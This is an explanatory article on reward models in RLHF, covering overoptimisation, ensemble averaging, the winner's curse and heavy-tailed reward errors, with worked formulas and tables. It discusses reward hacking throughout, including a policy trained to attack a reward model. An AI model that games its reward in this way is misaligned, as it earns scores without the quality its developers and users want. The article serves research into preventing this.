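# Reward model ensembles and comparisons between candidate outputs in reinforcement learning from human feedback

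## Reward models, comparisons and overoptimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT in 2022, and it has since become a standard step in building chat assistants.

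A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and makes mistakes. A language model trained against it for long enough will learn to produce answers that score well because of those mistakes. Two techniques reduce this problem. One combines the scores of several reward models in an ensemble, so that a single model's mistake counts for less. The other compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt instead of judging it alone.

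### One prompt through the pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, follows one prompt from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is, and it has two candidates (responses to the same prompt). Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa as president as of its last update and recommends checking a recent source. The annotator prefers GPT-4's answer.

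In its simplest form, the label records only which candidate the judge preferred, not why or by how much. Developers accept such limited information because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. The judge can also be a language model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system that took its helpfulness labels from people and its harmlessness labels from a language model.

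The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its final layer, the one that predicts the next word, swapped for a small layer that outputs one number. Write r(A) for the score of candidate A. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For each pair the Bradley–Terry loss is

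loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

and training lowers its average over the dataset.

Suppose that a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.3. The difference is 1.2, so the model assigns a probability of σ(1.2) = 0.77 to the annotator's choice of Ramaphosa, and the loss is −log 0.77 = 0.26. If the annotator had chosen Zuma, the loss would have been 1.46. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference is −(1 − 0.77) = −0.23, so the next update raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's. The slope gets closer to zero as the difference grows, which makes the push on the scores weaker.

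Adding 10 to both scores makes them 11.5 and 10.3. The difference is still 1.2, so the probability, the loss and the update don't change. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) state more generally in *Helping or Herding?* that if r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then r(x, y) + C(x) fits the preference data equally well for any value of C(x). This constant, the prompt offset, can differ between prompts, and the comparisons don't determine it. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another is therefore no evidence that the first answer is better.

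The offset is harmless with one reward model, since it shifts the scores of all candidates for a prompt equally, but it can do real damage when several models are combined. For example, a second reward model might give the Ramaphosa answer 11.0 and the Zuma answer 11.6, disagreeing with the first about which is better. Taking the lower score for each answer gives 1.5 and 0.3, which are both the first model's scores, so the second model has no effect. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty during training on the square of the two scores' sum, which pulls each pair towards being centred on zero. Reward models that learn from absolute labels, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", need no correction because the labels fix the offset.

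### Two ways of optimising against the score

The policy is the language model being trained or sampled from. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n candidates from the policy for a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights.

Larger n means harder optimisation, and researchers usually measure how hard by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new output distribution and the original one. This is the average, over the new distribution's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become. It is zero when nothing has changed, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-n the usual formula is

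KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Let u be the fraction of the original policy's outputs that score below a given candidate. For a single random sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1, while for the best of n samples it has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Sixteen samples give 1.8 nats, a thousand give 5.9 and sixty thousand give 10.0. When n is large, each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples.

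*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. In the paper's counterexample, a policy has two equally likely outputs, so best-of-n can move at most log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact for long responses, where the same text rarely appears twice among the n samples.

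The other way is to train the policy. The usual objective rewards high scores and charges for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

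Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The prompt offset cancels again, because it multiplies every candidate's weight and Z(x) by the same factor. In the running example, the reward difference multiplies the odds of the Ramaphosa answer over the Zuma answer by e^1.2, about 3.3, at β = 1 and by e^6, about 400, at β = 0.2.

Computing Z(x) is infeasible for a real language model because it sums over every possible response, so training uses reinforcement learning to approximate the optimum. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses, scores them, and makes those that score better than expected more probable, in small, limited steps. A second network, the value function, estimates the expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops that network and compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt.

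### What goes wrong under optimisation

A toy example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a policy with three possible outputs. Their probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% some spurious feature. Suppose that only the third output has the feature, so that the rewards come to 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Among the two common outputs the reward model ranks correctly, and a test on typical samples would find little wrong with it. The closed-form optimum then gives:

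| KL penalty β | Probability of the third output | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The reward rises with each row of the table. True quality improves at first, while the policy mostly shifts probability from the second output to the first, then collapses as the rare bad output comes to dominate. This is overoptimisation, in which reward model scores keep rising while true quality stalls or falls. Many authors call it reward hacking, though *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reserves that term for the wider class of behaviour that earns reward in ways the developer would not endorse. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a mundane real case in which the reward model had learned to give high scores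 to responses containing apologies.

Measuring overoptimisation directly is expensive, because people must judge the true quality of many outputs at every stage of optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost with a design that later work still copies. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, as the true quality of outputs. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the response with the higher score was always marked as preferred. They used those labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score throughout.

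The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to each proxy, the curves were:

- best-of-n: gold score = d·(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d·(a − b·log d)

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero gain at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held at n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit after the fact. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so their curves peaked higher and turned down later. A larger policy gained less but peaked at nearly the same distance. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

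In Gao and colleagues' runs, the gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, so the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings.

What a remedy can do depends on why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for high proxy scores would then partly select for noise, and if the gold score and the noise had equal variance, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold score on average. The gold score would therefore never decline under this model. A decline requires errors that grow as outputs move away from the training data. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy extrapolates that pattern,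 and optimisation pushes the policy to lengths at which it no longer holds. They expect failures of this kind to account for most of the fall.

The models in that experiment belong to the GPT-3 generation, but the pattern persists in newer ones. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to test how much the preference data limits the gain. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gold score grows as the square root of log M, which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over this 500-fold increase in data. For the smallest proxies, log M fits about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Their theory also implies that the sensible KL distance grows only with log M, and that going further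 risks overoptimisation.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall there. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, the decline can begin before training has completed one pass through the data.

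Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not measure any gap between the gold reward model's scores and what people want. They also caution that reward models may closely resemble one another, in which case a proxy's errors measured against a gold model could differ from its errors measured against people's preferences.

### Three things called variance

Papers on RLHF use the word "variance" for three different problems, and a method that reduces one may do nothing for the others.

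Policy-gradient variance arises in the reinforcement learning step. PPO and GRPO use a limited sample of responses to estimate how to change the policy, so the estimate varies from sample to sample. This noise would exist even with a perfect reward model. Using more samples reduces it, as does subtracting a baseline, which PPO's value function provides.

Preference data contains label noise. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used Gao's design to show that ensembles reduce overoptimisation. They put typical agreement between annotators at 60–75% and flipped a quarter of their labels to imitate it. People are also inconsistent with their own earlier judgments. In a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. In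 *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced most disagreements between annotators to vague tasks and differences of taste in style. More labels will not remove those disagreements, and "noise" may be the wrong word for much of this inconsistency.

The remaining kind is variance between reward models, the main subject from here on. Reward models trained in the same way on the same comparisons, with only the random seed changed, differ in ways that barely show up in standard tests. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, and within each set the standard deviation of test accuracy was about one percentage point or less. Yet two of these models from different pretraining runs ranked different outputs first among 16 candidates more than half the time, on both summarisation and dialogue.

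Some of the disagreement in raw scores could come from prompt offsets alone. To test this, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, gave ten reward models the same responses. They found a typical standard deviation of around two points, where a two-point gap between candidates corresponds to an 88% preference. The difference between each model's scores for the preferred and the rejected response, in which any offset cancels, also varied substantially, so the models disagreed about the candidates themselves. They disagreed even though all ten shared a single frozen language model and differed only in their scoring layers, which had about 20,000 trainable parameters in total.

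## Which errors averaging removes and which it leaves

The simplest way to combine reward models is to average their scores. Banerjee and colleagues found that ten models gave ten different score differences for the same pair of candidates. At most one of these can be right, and averaging cancels some of the errors. It does not cancel an error that every model makes, however many models the ensemble contains.

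### Shared error and a member's own error

For one candidate, write the score from ensemble member j as

score = true quality + c + u_j

Here c is the error common to all members, and u_j is the error specific to member j. If every member overrates long answers by half a point, that half point is part of c. If one member also gives extra credit for bullet points, that credit is part of its u_j. Both errors vary from candidate to candidate. The split leaves out prompt offsets, which cannot affect which candidate wins.

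Suppose that each member's total error has variance σ² and that the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. Then c has variance ρσ² and each u_j has variance (1 − ρ)σ². The variance of the mean of k errors is 1/k² times the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances:

variance of the mean error = [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²]/k² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k

Adding members shrinks only the part that contains k. With σ² = 1 the formula gives:

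| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

At ρ = 0.6, adding four members to a single reward model lowers the variance from 1 to 0.68. Adding another 95 lowers it only to 0.604, and no number of members brings it below 0.6.

Equivalently, k members do as well as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.6, five members are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and an unlimited number to 1.7. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* tested real models and found that a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5. That estimate is rough because the test used another learned judge as its measure of true quality. Random noise in that judge's scores enters every member's measured error, so it looks like shared error and makes the panel seem less diverse than it is. Mistakes the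 judge shares with the members would bias the estimate the other way.

Disagreement between members is a poor guide to how much error remains. With five members and σ² = 1, the expected variance of their scores around their own mean is 0.8 at ρ = 0 and 0.32 at ρ = 0.6, so the members disagree less in the ensemble with more remaining error. More data of the same kind would not help, because adding any amount to a candidate's true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Determining c requires outside evidence about quality.

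### How selection magnifies error

Errors that average to zero over all candidates can still do harm, because selecting for high scores partly selects for large positive errors.

If 16 candidates are equally good and a reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the candidate with the largest error wins. The largest of 16 normal draws averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so a single reward model overstates the winner's score by an average of 1.77σ. Averaging five members with independent errors reduces the standard deviation to √0.2 × σ ≈ 0.45σ and the overstatement to 0.79σ. If the members' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, the standard deviation is √0.68 × σ ≈ 0.82σ and the overstatement is 1.46σ, about what a single model would produce when choosing among eight or nine candidates. Even an unlimited number of members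 would leave an overstatement of 1.37σ.

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. It can occur even with one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives an example in which a proposed change makes a system worse by an amount e, and the measurement of that change is unbiased, with an error whose standard deviation is also e. If the developer accepts the change only when the measurement shows an improvement, the measurements of accepted changes are too high by 1.53e on average.

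Candidates usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's high score reflects real quality. If quality and error are both normally distributed, the fraction that does so equals quality's share of the total variance in scores, as in the noisy-proxy example from Gao and colleagues. The table applies this split to best-of-16, with σ² = 1 and, in the last two rows, a quality variance of 1.

| | One model | Five members, ρ = 0.6 | Five members, ρ = 0 |
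|---|---|---|---|
| Overstatement, candidates equally good | 1.77 | 1.46 | 0.79 |
| Overstatement, quality varies | 1.25 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| Real gain over an average candidate | 1.25 | 1.36 | 1.61 |

With a perfect reward model, the gain would be 1.77. An ensemble of five members at ρ = 0.6 removes about a quarter of the overstatement but adds only 9% to the real gain. So an ensemble can make scores noticeably less inflated while barely improving the outputs.

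The best-of-32 experiment in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows a similar imbalance. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each school mathematics problem, and judges picked one. On 120 test problems, choosing by the mean score of five judges gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than choosing by a single judge did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Counting a correct answer as 1, the overstatement fell by 0.107, almost four times as much. Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so these figures may not hold for stronger models.

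When large errors are rare, the overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates, n. If the mean error has tails no heavier than a normal distribution with variance v, the expected overstatement is at most √(2v·log n), even when the errors of different candidates are related. Going from 16 candidates to 256 raises this limit by 41%. On average, the winner's true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice this limit.

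Errors concentrated on rare responses can do far more damage. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) derives a worst case in which the loss grows with √n times the reward model's root-mean-square error. A kind of response with probability 3/n appears at least once among n samples about 95% of the time, yet it has little weight in an average over typical outputs. With n = 300 and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, a reward model could overrate 1% of responses by a full point and score all the others correctly. A set of 300 samples would almost always include one of the overrated responses. If only one member of a five-member ensemble makes this mistake, averaging reduces the error to 0.2 points, but if all five make it, the error remains a full point.

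### From reward error to the trained policy

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, extend the argument from choosing among samples to training with a KL penalty. They study the closed-form optimum given earlier, in which training on a reward r multiplies the probability of response y by

w_r(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Z(x)

Let r* be the true reward. Because w_r averages to one over the reference policy's outputs, the change in average true reward is a covariance over those outputs:

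gain from training on r = Cov(r*, w_r)

Training helps to the extent that it multiplies the probability of good responses by more than that of bad ones. Now let the available reward model be r* + N, where N is its error. Subtracting its gain from the gain of a policy trained on r* itself gives the true reward lost:

loss = Cov(r*, w_r*·(1 − exp(N/β)/E*[exp(N/β)]))

E* is the average over outputs of the policy trained on r*.

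In the three-output example from the previous section, the loss is 0.07 at β = 0.1, 0.12 at β = 0.05 and 0.43 at β = 0.02. The loss has a ceiling, which in this example is 0.5, the difference in quality between the best output and the worst. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss as growing exponentially with the reward error and with 1/β, but that is true of the factor exp(N/β), which shifts probability between responses, and not of the loss itself.

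To get from this formula to ensembles, they bound how far two policies can differ when their reward models, r and s, are close:

difference in average true reward ≤ C·sd(r*)·‖r − s‖

Here sd(r*) is the standard deviation of the true reward over the reference policy's outputs, and ‖r − s‖ is the root-mean-square difference between the two models' scores on those outputs. The constant C is at most exp(2B/β)/β, where B is the largest absolute score that either model gives. The proof gradually turns s into r and bounds how fast the weights w can change along the way.

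Their Theorem 3 applies the bound to the mean of n reward models drawn independently from one distribution, for example by repeating the same training run with new random seeds. If r̄ is the expected reward over that distribution, the mean's expected squared distance from r̄ is proportional to 1/n, so its typical distance shrinks as 1/√n. The bound then implies that the true reward of the policy trained on the mean approaches that of the policy trained on r̄ at the same rate.

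Averaging removes each training run's departure from r̄ but leaves the shared error r̄ − r*, which is c in the notation above. A large ensemble is therefore as good as the true reward if r̄ equals r*. If the runs share a bias, the ensemble converges just as reliably to a policy that exploits it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer this as an explanation of what Eisenstein and colleagues called herding, in which ensembles keep the mistakes their members share. They write out the proof only for r̄ = r*, but the same steps work for any r̄ because the bound holds for any two bounded reward models.

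The theorem shows that the bound on the loss falls as members are added, and how fast, but it is much less informative about how many members a developer needs. With scores between −1 and 1, the limit on C is 7.4 at β = 1 and about 5 billion at β = 0.1. Suppose each member has a root-mean-square error of 0.1, with no shared bias, and sd(r*) is 0.5. At β = 1 the bound on the loss is 0.37 for one member and 0.17 for five. At β = 0.1 it takes about 6 × 10^16 members to bring the bound below 1, even though the loss can never exceed 2. The actual loss may be far smaller than the bound, but at weak KL penalties, where overoptimisation is worst, the theorem offers no useful guarantee for an ensemble of five.

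The assumption that ensemble members are independent draws from a distribution suits an ensemble made by changing seeds. It fits less well when a developer picks a handful of different pretrained models, because no obvious distribution produced them and there may be no more models to draw.

The theorem also applies to the exact optimum, which common training algorithms do not reach. In experiments on summarisation and safety, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n with up to 10,000 samples came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. A policy that does not reach the optimum may exploit an error less than the formula predicts, or in a different way.

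They ran no experiment on ensembles because, they said, earlier work had already established the effect. But their covariance formula suggests an experiment that would take little compute, since it doesn't require training a policy. A researcher could sample responses from the reference policy, score them with both the ensemble and a gold reward model, and estimate the loss at any β. In their tests, the estimates of reward gain usually settled within a thousand samples per prompt, though small values of β needed more.

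### When errors have heavy tails

Theorem 3 also requires bounded rewards, which rules out heavy-tailed errors, the kind that averaging handles worst. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) as x grows. Power laws have heavy tails, unlike the normal distribution, whose tail is light.

When a sum of independent heavy-tailed errors is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because several are fairly large. A single member can therefore make an ensemble's mean badly wrong. Suppose that the chance of an error above x is x^(−3) for large x. For the mean of five independent members to exceed x, one member's error usually has to exceed 5x. Any of the five could do this, so the probability is about 5·(5x)^(−3), and averaging makes a large error 25 times rarer. With normal errors, averaging five members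 makes an error above 4σ more than a hundred trillion times rarer. The variance falls to a fifth in both cases, so comparing variances would miss this difference. With even heavier tails, averaging may not help at all. For example, the mean of any number of independent Cauchy-distributed errors has the same distribution as one of them.

A KL penalty gives little protection against such errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero. Their construction raises the total probability of responses that score above a threshold t to c/t, where c is a chosen constant. These responses contribute at least c to the average reward, while the divergence is roughly c/t times the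 logarithm of the factor by which their probability rose. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

With the x^(−3) tail, c = 10 and t = 10,000, the policy produces an extreme response once in a thousand responses. This raises its average reward by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. If the reward were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require 50 nats. Averaging five independent members increases the divergence in the heavy-tailed case only from about 0.020 to 0.023 nats. If the extreme reward is due to error, the policy can gain all this reward with no improvement in true quality, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. They claim only that the penalty does not prevent such a policy, not that training will find one.

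They also proved that if error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true quality rise without limit. Without independence, this result can fail even when the error averages to zero at every level of quality. In one of their counterexamples, quality is normal with variance 1, and the error has variance 4 when quality lies between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores never brings average quality above 1.

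Averaging can fix the problem in this example if the members' errors are independent. Five members reduce the error variance from 4 to 0.8, which is less than the variance of quality, and the highest scores then go to excellent responses. If the errors are correlated at ρ = 0.6, the variance is 2.7 with five members and stays above 2.4 however many are added, so the problem remains.

Evidence on whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors is limited. Kwa and colleagues examined the score distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring strings found one that raised the reward by only about 1.9 points and was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would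 require a KL divergence of 13 nats. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Kwa and colleagues think a dependence between error and quality explains the decline in Gao's experiments better than heavy tails do.

A more recent experiment did produce heavy tails. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which received raw tokens without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than normal. The attacked model's score kept rising, while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. Because the setup was deliberately adversarial, the experiment shows that a policy can find such errors but not how often this happens in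 ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues proposed replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which imposes a much larger penalty for making a few responses vastly more probable. They proved that this limits the possible gain in reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, and in the attack the separate model's score levelled off instead of falling. Part of that improvement may come simply from a stronger penalty, because they used the same coefficient throughout and the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence at the orders they tested.

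Best-of-n has the same kind of built-in limit, because it can make a response at most n times as probable as before. But its expected reward grows faster when tails are heavy. Under one heavy-tailed distribution that Zhang and colleagues cover, where the chance of exceeding x falls as exp(−√x), the highest of n scores grows roughly as (log n)². Going from 16 to 256 candidates then multiplies the highest score by about four, compared with about 1.4 under a normal distribution.

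A developer can also rule out unlimited errors by clipping each member's score to a fixed range before averaging. But clipping discards real differences in value when those differences are extreme. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a trading agent would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses if its reward didn't reflect them.

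## How ensemble members are made to differ, and what they cost

Averaging reduces only the errors that ensemble members do not share, so the benefit of an ensemble depends heavily on how a developer makes its members differ. The methods that change the most about each member also take the most compute, and much of the research is on substitutes that take less.

Reward model ensembles were already in use in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare short video clips of an agent's behaviour and fitted several reward predictors to the comparisons. Each predictor learned from its own random sample, as large as the full dataset but drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared more than once and others not at all. The researchers normalised each predictor's output before averaging so that the predictor with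 the widest range of scores would not dominate the mean.

Those predictors were small networks, and training several took little compute. When the reward model is a language model, each member can add billions of parameters. The table gives rough resource requirements for scoring with five members built on a 7-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter. LoRA adapters are small trainable additions to a frozen network.

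| Source of difference | What each member has of its own | Memory for weights | Full passes per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | All weights, from its own pretraining run | 70 GB | 5 |
| Fine-tuning seed or resampled data | All weights, from a shared pretraining run | 70 GB | 5 |
| LoRA adapters | An adapter and a scoring layer | 14.2 GB | 5 |
| Separate heads | A scoring layer | 14 GB | 1 |
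| Dropout in the last layer | A random mask, drawn at scoring time | 14 GB | 1 |
| Bayesian last layer | Nothing; a formula gives the spread | 14.1 GB | 1 |

Memory is often a tighter limit than scoring time. A reward model scores a finished response in one forward pass, whereas the policy needs a pass for every token it generates. But PPO already keeps the policy, the reference model and the value function in memory, which leaves little room for five large reward models.

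### Separate pretraining and fine-tuning runs

The members of a pretrain ensemble differ from pretraining onward, while those of a finetune ensemble share a pretrained model and differ only in the final training on preferences. To compare the two, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). Each run's random seed set its starting weights and which part of the pretraining corpus it used. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which produced the 25 reward models per task and size described earlier.

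These models had nearly equal test accuracy but gave different scores to the outputs that one of them had selected. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, the summary that an XL model scored highest out of 64 beat an average summary by 2.21 points on that model's own scores. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 when scored by models from other runs. So 11% of the apparent gain disappears with a new fine-tuning seed, and 24% with a new pretraining seed. Some of the remaining 1.68 points may be error that all the runs share.

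As reinforcement learning changed the policy, the reward models' rankings of its summaries diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models came from different pretraining runs.

On TL;DR, ensembles of five reward models had higher win rates than single models, and pretrain ensembles had the highest. Each model or ensemble picked the best of 64 summaries, with ensembles using the mean of their members' scores. A larger reward model, T5-XXL, compared the picks with ordinary samples from the same policy.

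| Reward model | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Finetune ensemble | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% |

At XL size, varying only the fine-tuning seed gave less than half the gain of varying the pretraining seed. The table also compares ensembles with single models that have fewer parameters in total. A pretrain ensemble of five large models (3.85 billion parameters) did no better than one XL model (3 billion), and five base models (1.1 billion) did far worse than one large model (770 million). On a dialogue dataset called Helpfulness, however, five large models beat one XL model, by 79.2% to 77.9%. These results suggest that a developer with enough memory for a larger reward model should consider that before an ensemble, unless they need the ensemble's spread for something else.

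T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data as the models it evaluated, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the XL comparison using PaLM 2 as the evaluator, a general language model not trained on that data. With best-of-n, both kinds of ensemble still beat single models on both tasks. The pretrain ensemble's advantage over the finetune ensemble was statistically significant on TL;DR but not on Helpfulness.

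Pretraining diversity helped most when the reward models were weak and the optimisation was strong. In reinforcement learning on Helpfulness with base-size reward models and a weak KL penalty, the policy's final score under T5-XXL was −0.35 with a single model, 0.04 with a finetune ensemble and 1.22 with a pretrain ensemble. With XL reward models and the same penalty, the scores were 2.32, 2.48 and 2.55. On a third task, which rewarded only factual accuracy in summaries, the two kinds of ensemble performed about equally and barely better than single models. The members of pretrain ensembles still shared some serious errors.

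It is unclear how much disagreement a new pretraining seed would add in today's much larger models. At base size, two reward models from the same pretraining run chose the same summary out of 16 in 70% of cases, and two from different runs did so in 45%. At XL size, about three billion parameters, the figures were 57% and 40%. The gap shrank because fine-tuning alone produced more disagreement in the larger models. Even the XL models are small by current standards, but repeating the experiment with frontier models would mean paying for several pretraining runs at that scale.

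Varying the seed only in fine-tuning takes far less compute than varying it in pretraining, but it changes much less. In a network trained from scratch, the seed sets every starting weight. When a developer fine-tunes a language model, the seed sets only the scoring layer's starting weights and the randomness of training, such as the order of the data. This may explain why Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that different seeds were enough to produce diverse reward functions for control tasks, while researchers who fine-tune language models often have not.

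Resampling the preference data adds some variety without extra computation. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, gave every comparison a weight of either 2 or 0 for each member, with equal probability. Each member learned from about half of the comparisons, and any two members shared only a quarter of the dataset. Sampling with replacement, as Christiano and colleagues did, gives each member about 63% of the dataset and any two members 40% in common. With either method, each member learns from fewer distinct comparisons and so may be less accurate. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned each member's whole network, but selecting new comparisons for labelling based on the members' disagreement worked no better than selecting them at random. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

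### Adapters and heads on a shared network

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids storing a complete network for each member. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

output = W·z + B·A·z

If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 8, A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Each member has its own A and B for every adapted layer, plus its own scoring layer. The members share one copy of W, but each adapter changes the signals that later layers receive, so five members still need five passes.

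Separate heads need even less computation. The members share the whole network up to its final internal representation of the response, and each has its own scoring layer on top. The network computes the representation once, and each extra score then takes only a few thousand multiplications.

Developers don't always get these savings. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models on a frozen 2-billion-parameter model. Together, the ten took up roughly 90 GB, although the parts that differed would fit in about 80 KB. One copy of the frozen model with ten heads would have needed about a tenth of the storage.

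Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared three designs, each with three members based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. If M is the number of parameters in the main network, L in a scoring layer and A in an adapter, then k members need:

- separate models: k(M + L)
- separate heads: M + kL
- LoRA adapters: M + kL + kA

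Adapters alone worked poorly because the language model had no prior training in predicting rewards. Zhang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the whole network, including all its heads, on one set of preferences, then trained the adapters and heads on another. Every member shared any mistakes learned in the first stage.

In best-of-n with up to 200 candidates, separate models and LoRA adapters gave the highest win rates, as judged by GPT-4. In PPO, separate models did not fit in memory, and LoRA did best among the remaining designs. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the PPO policy trained with LoRA scored 4.35 and the one trained with separate heads scored 4.20. Each score has an uncertainty of about 0.1, barely less than the difference between them, so LoRA's lead over separate heads is uncertain.

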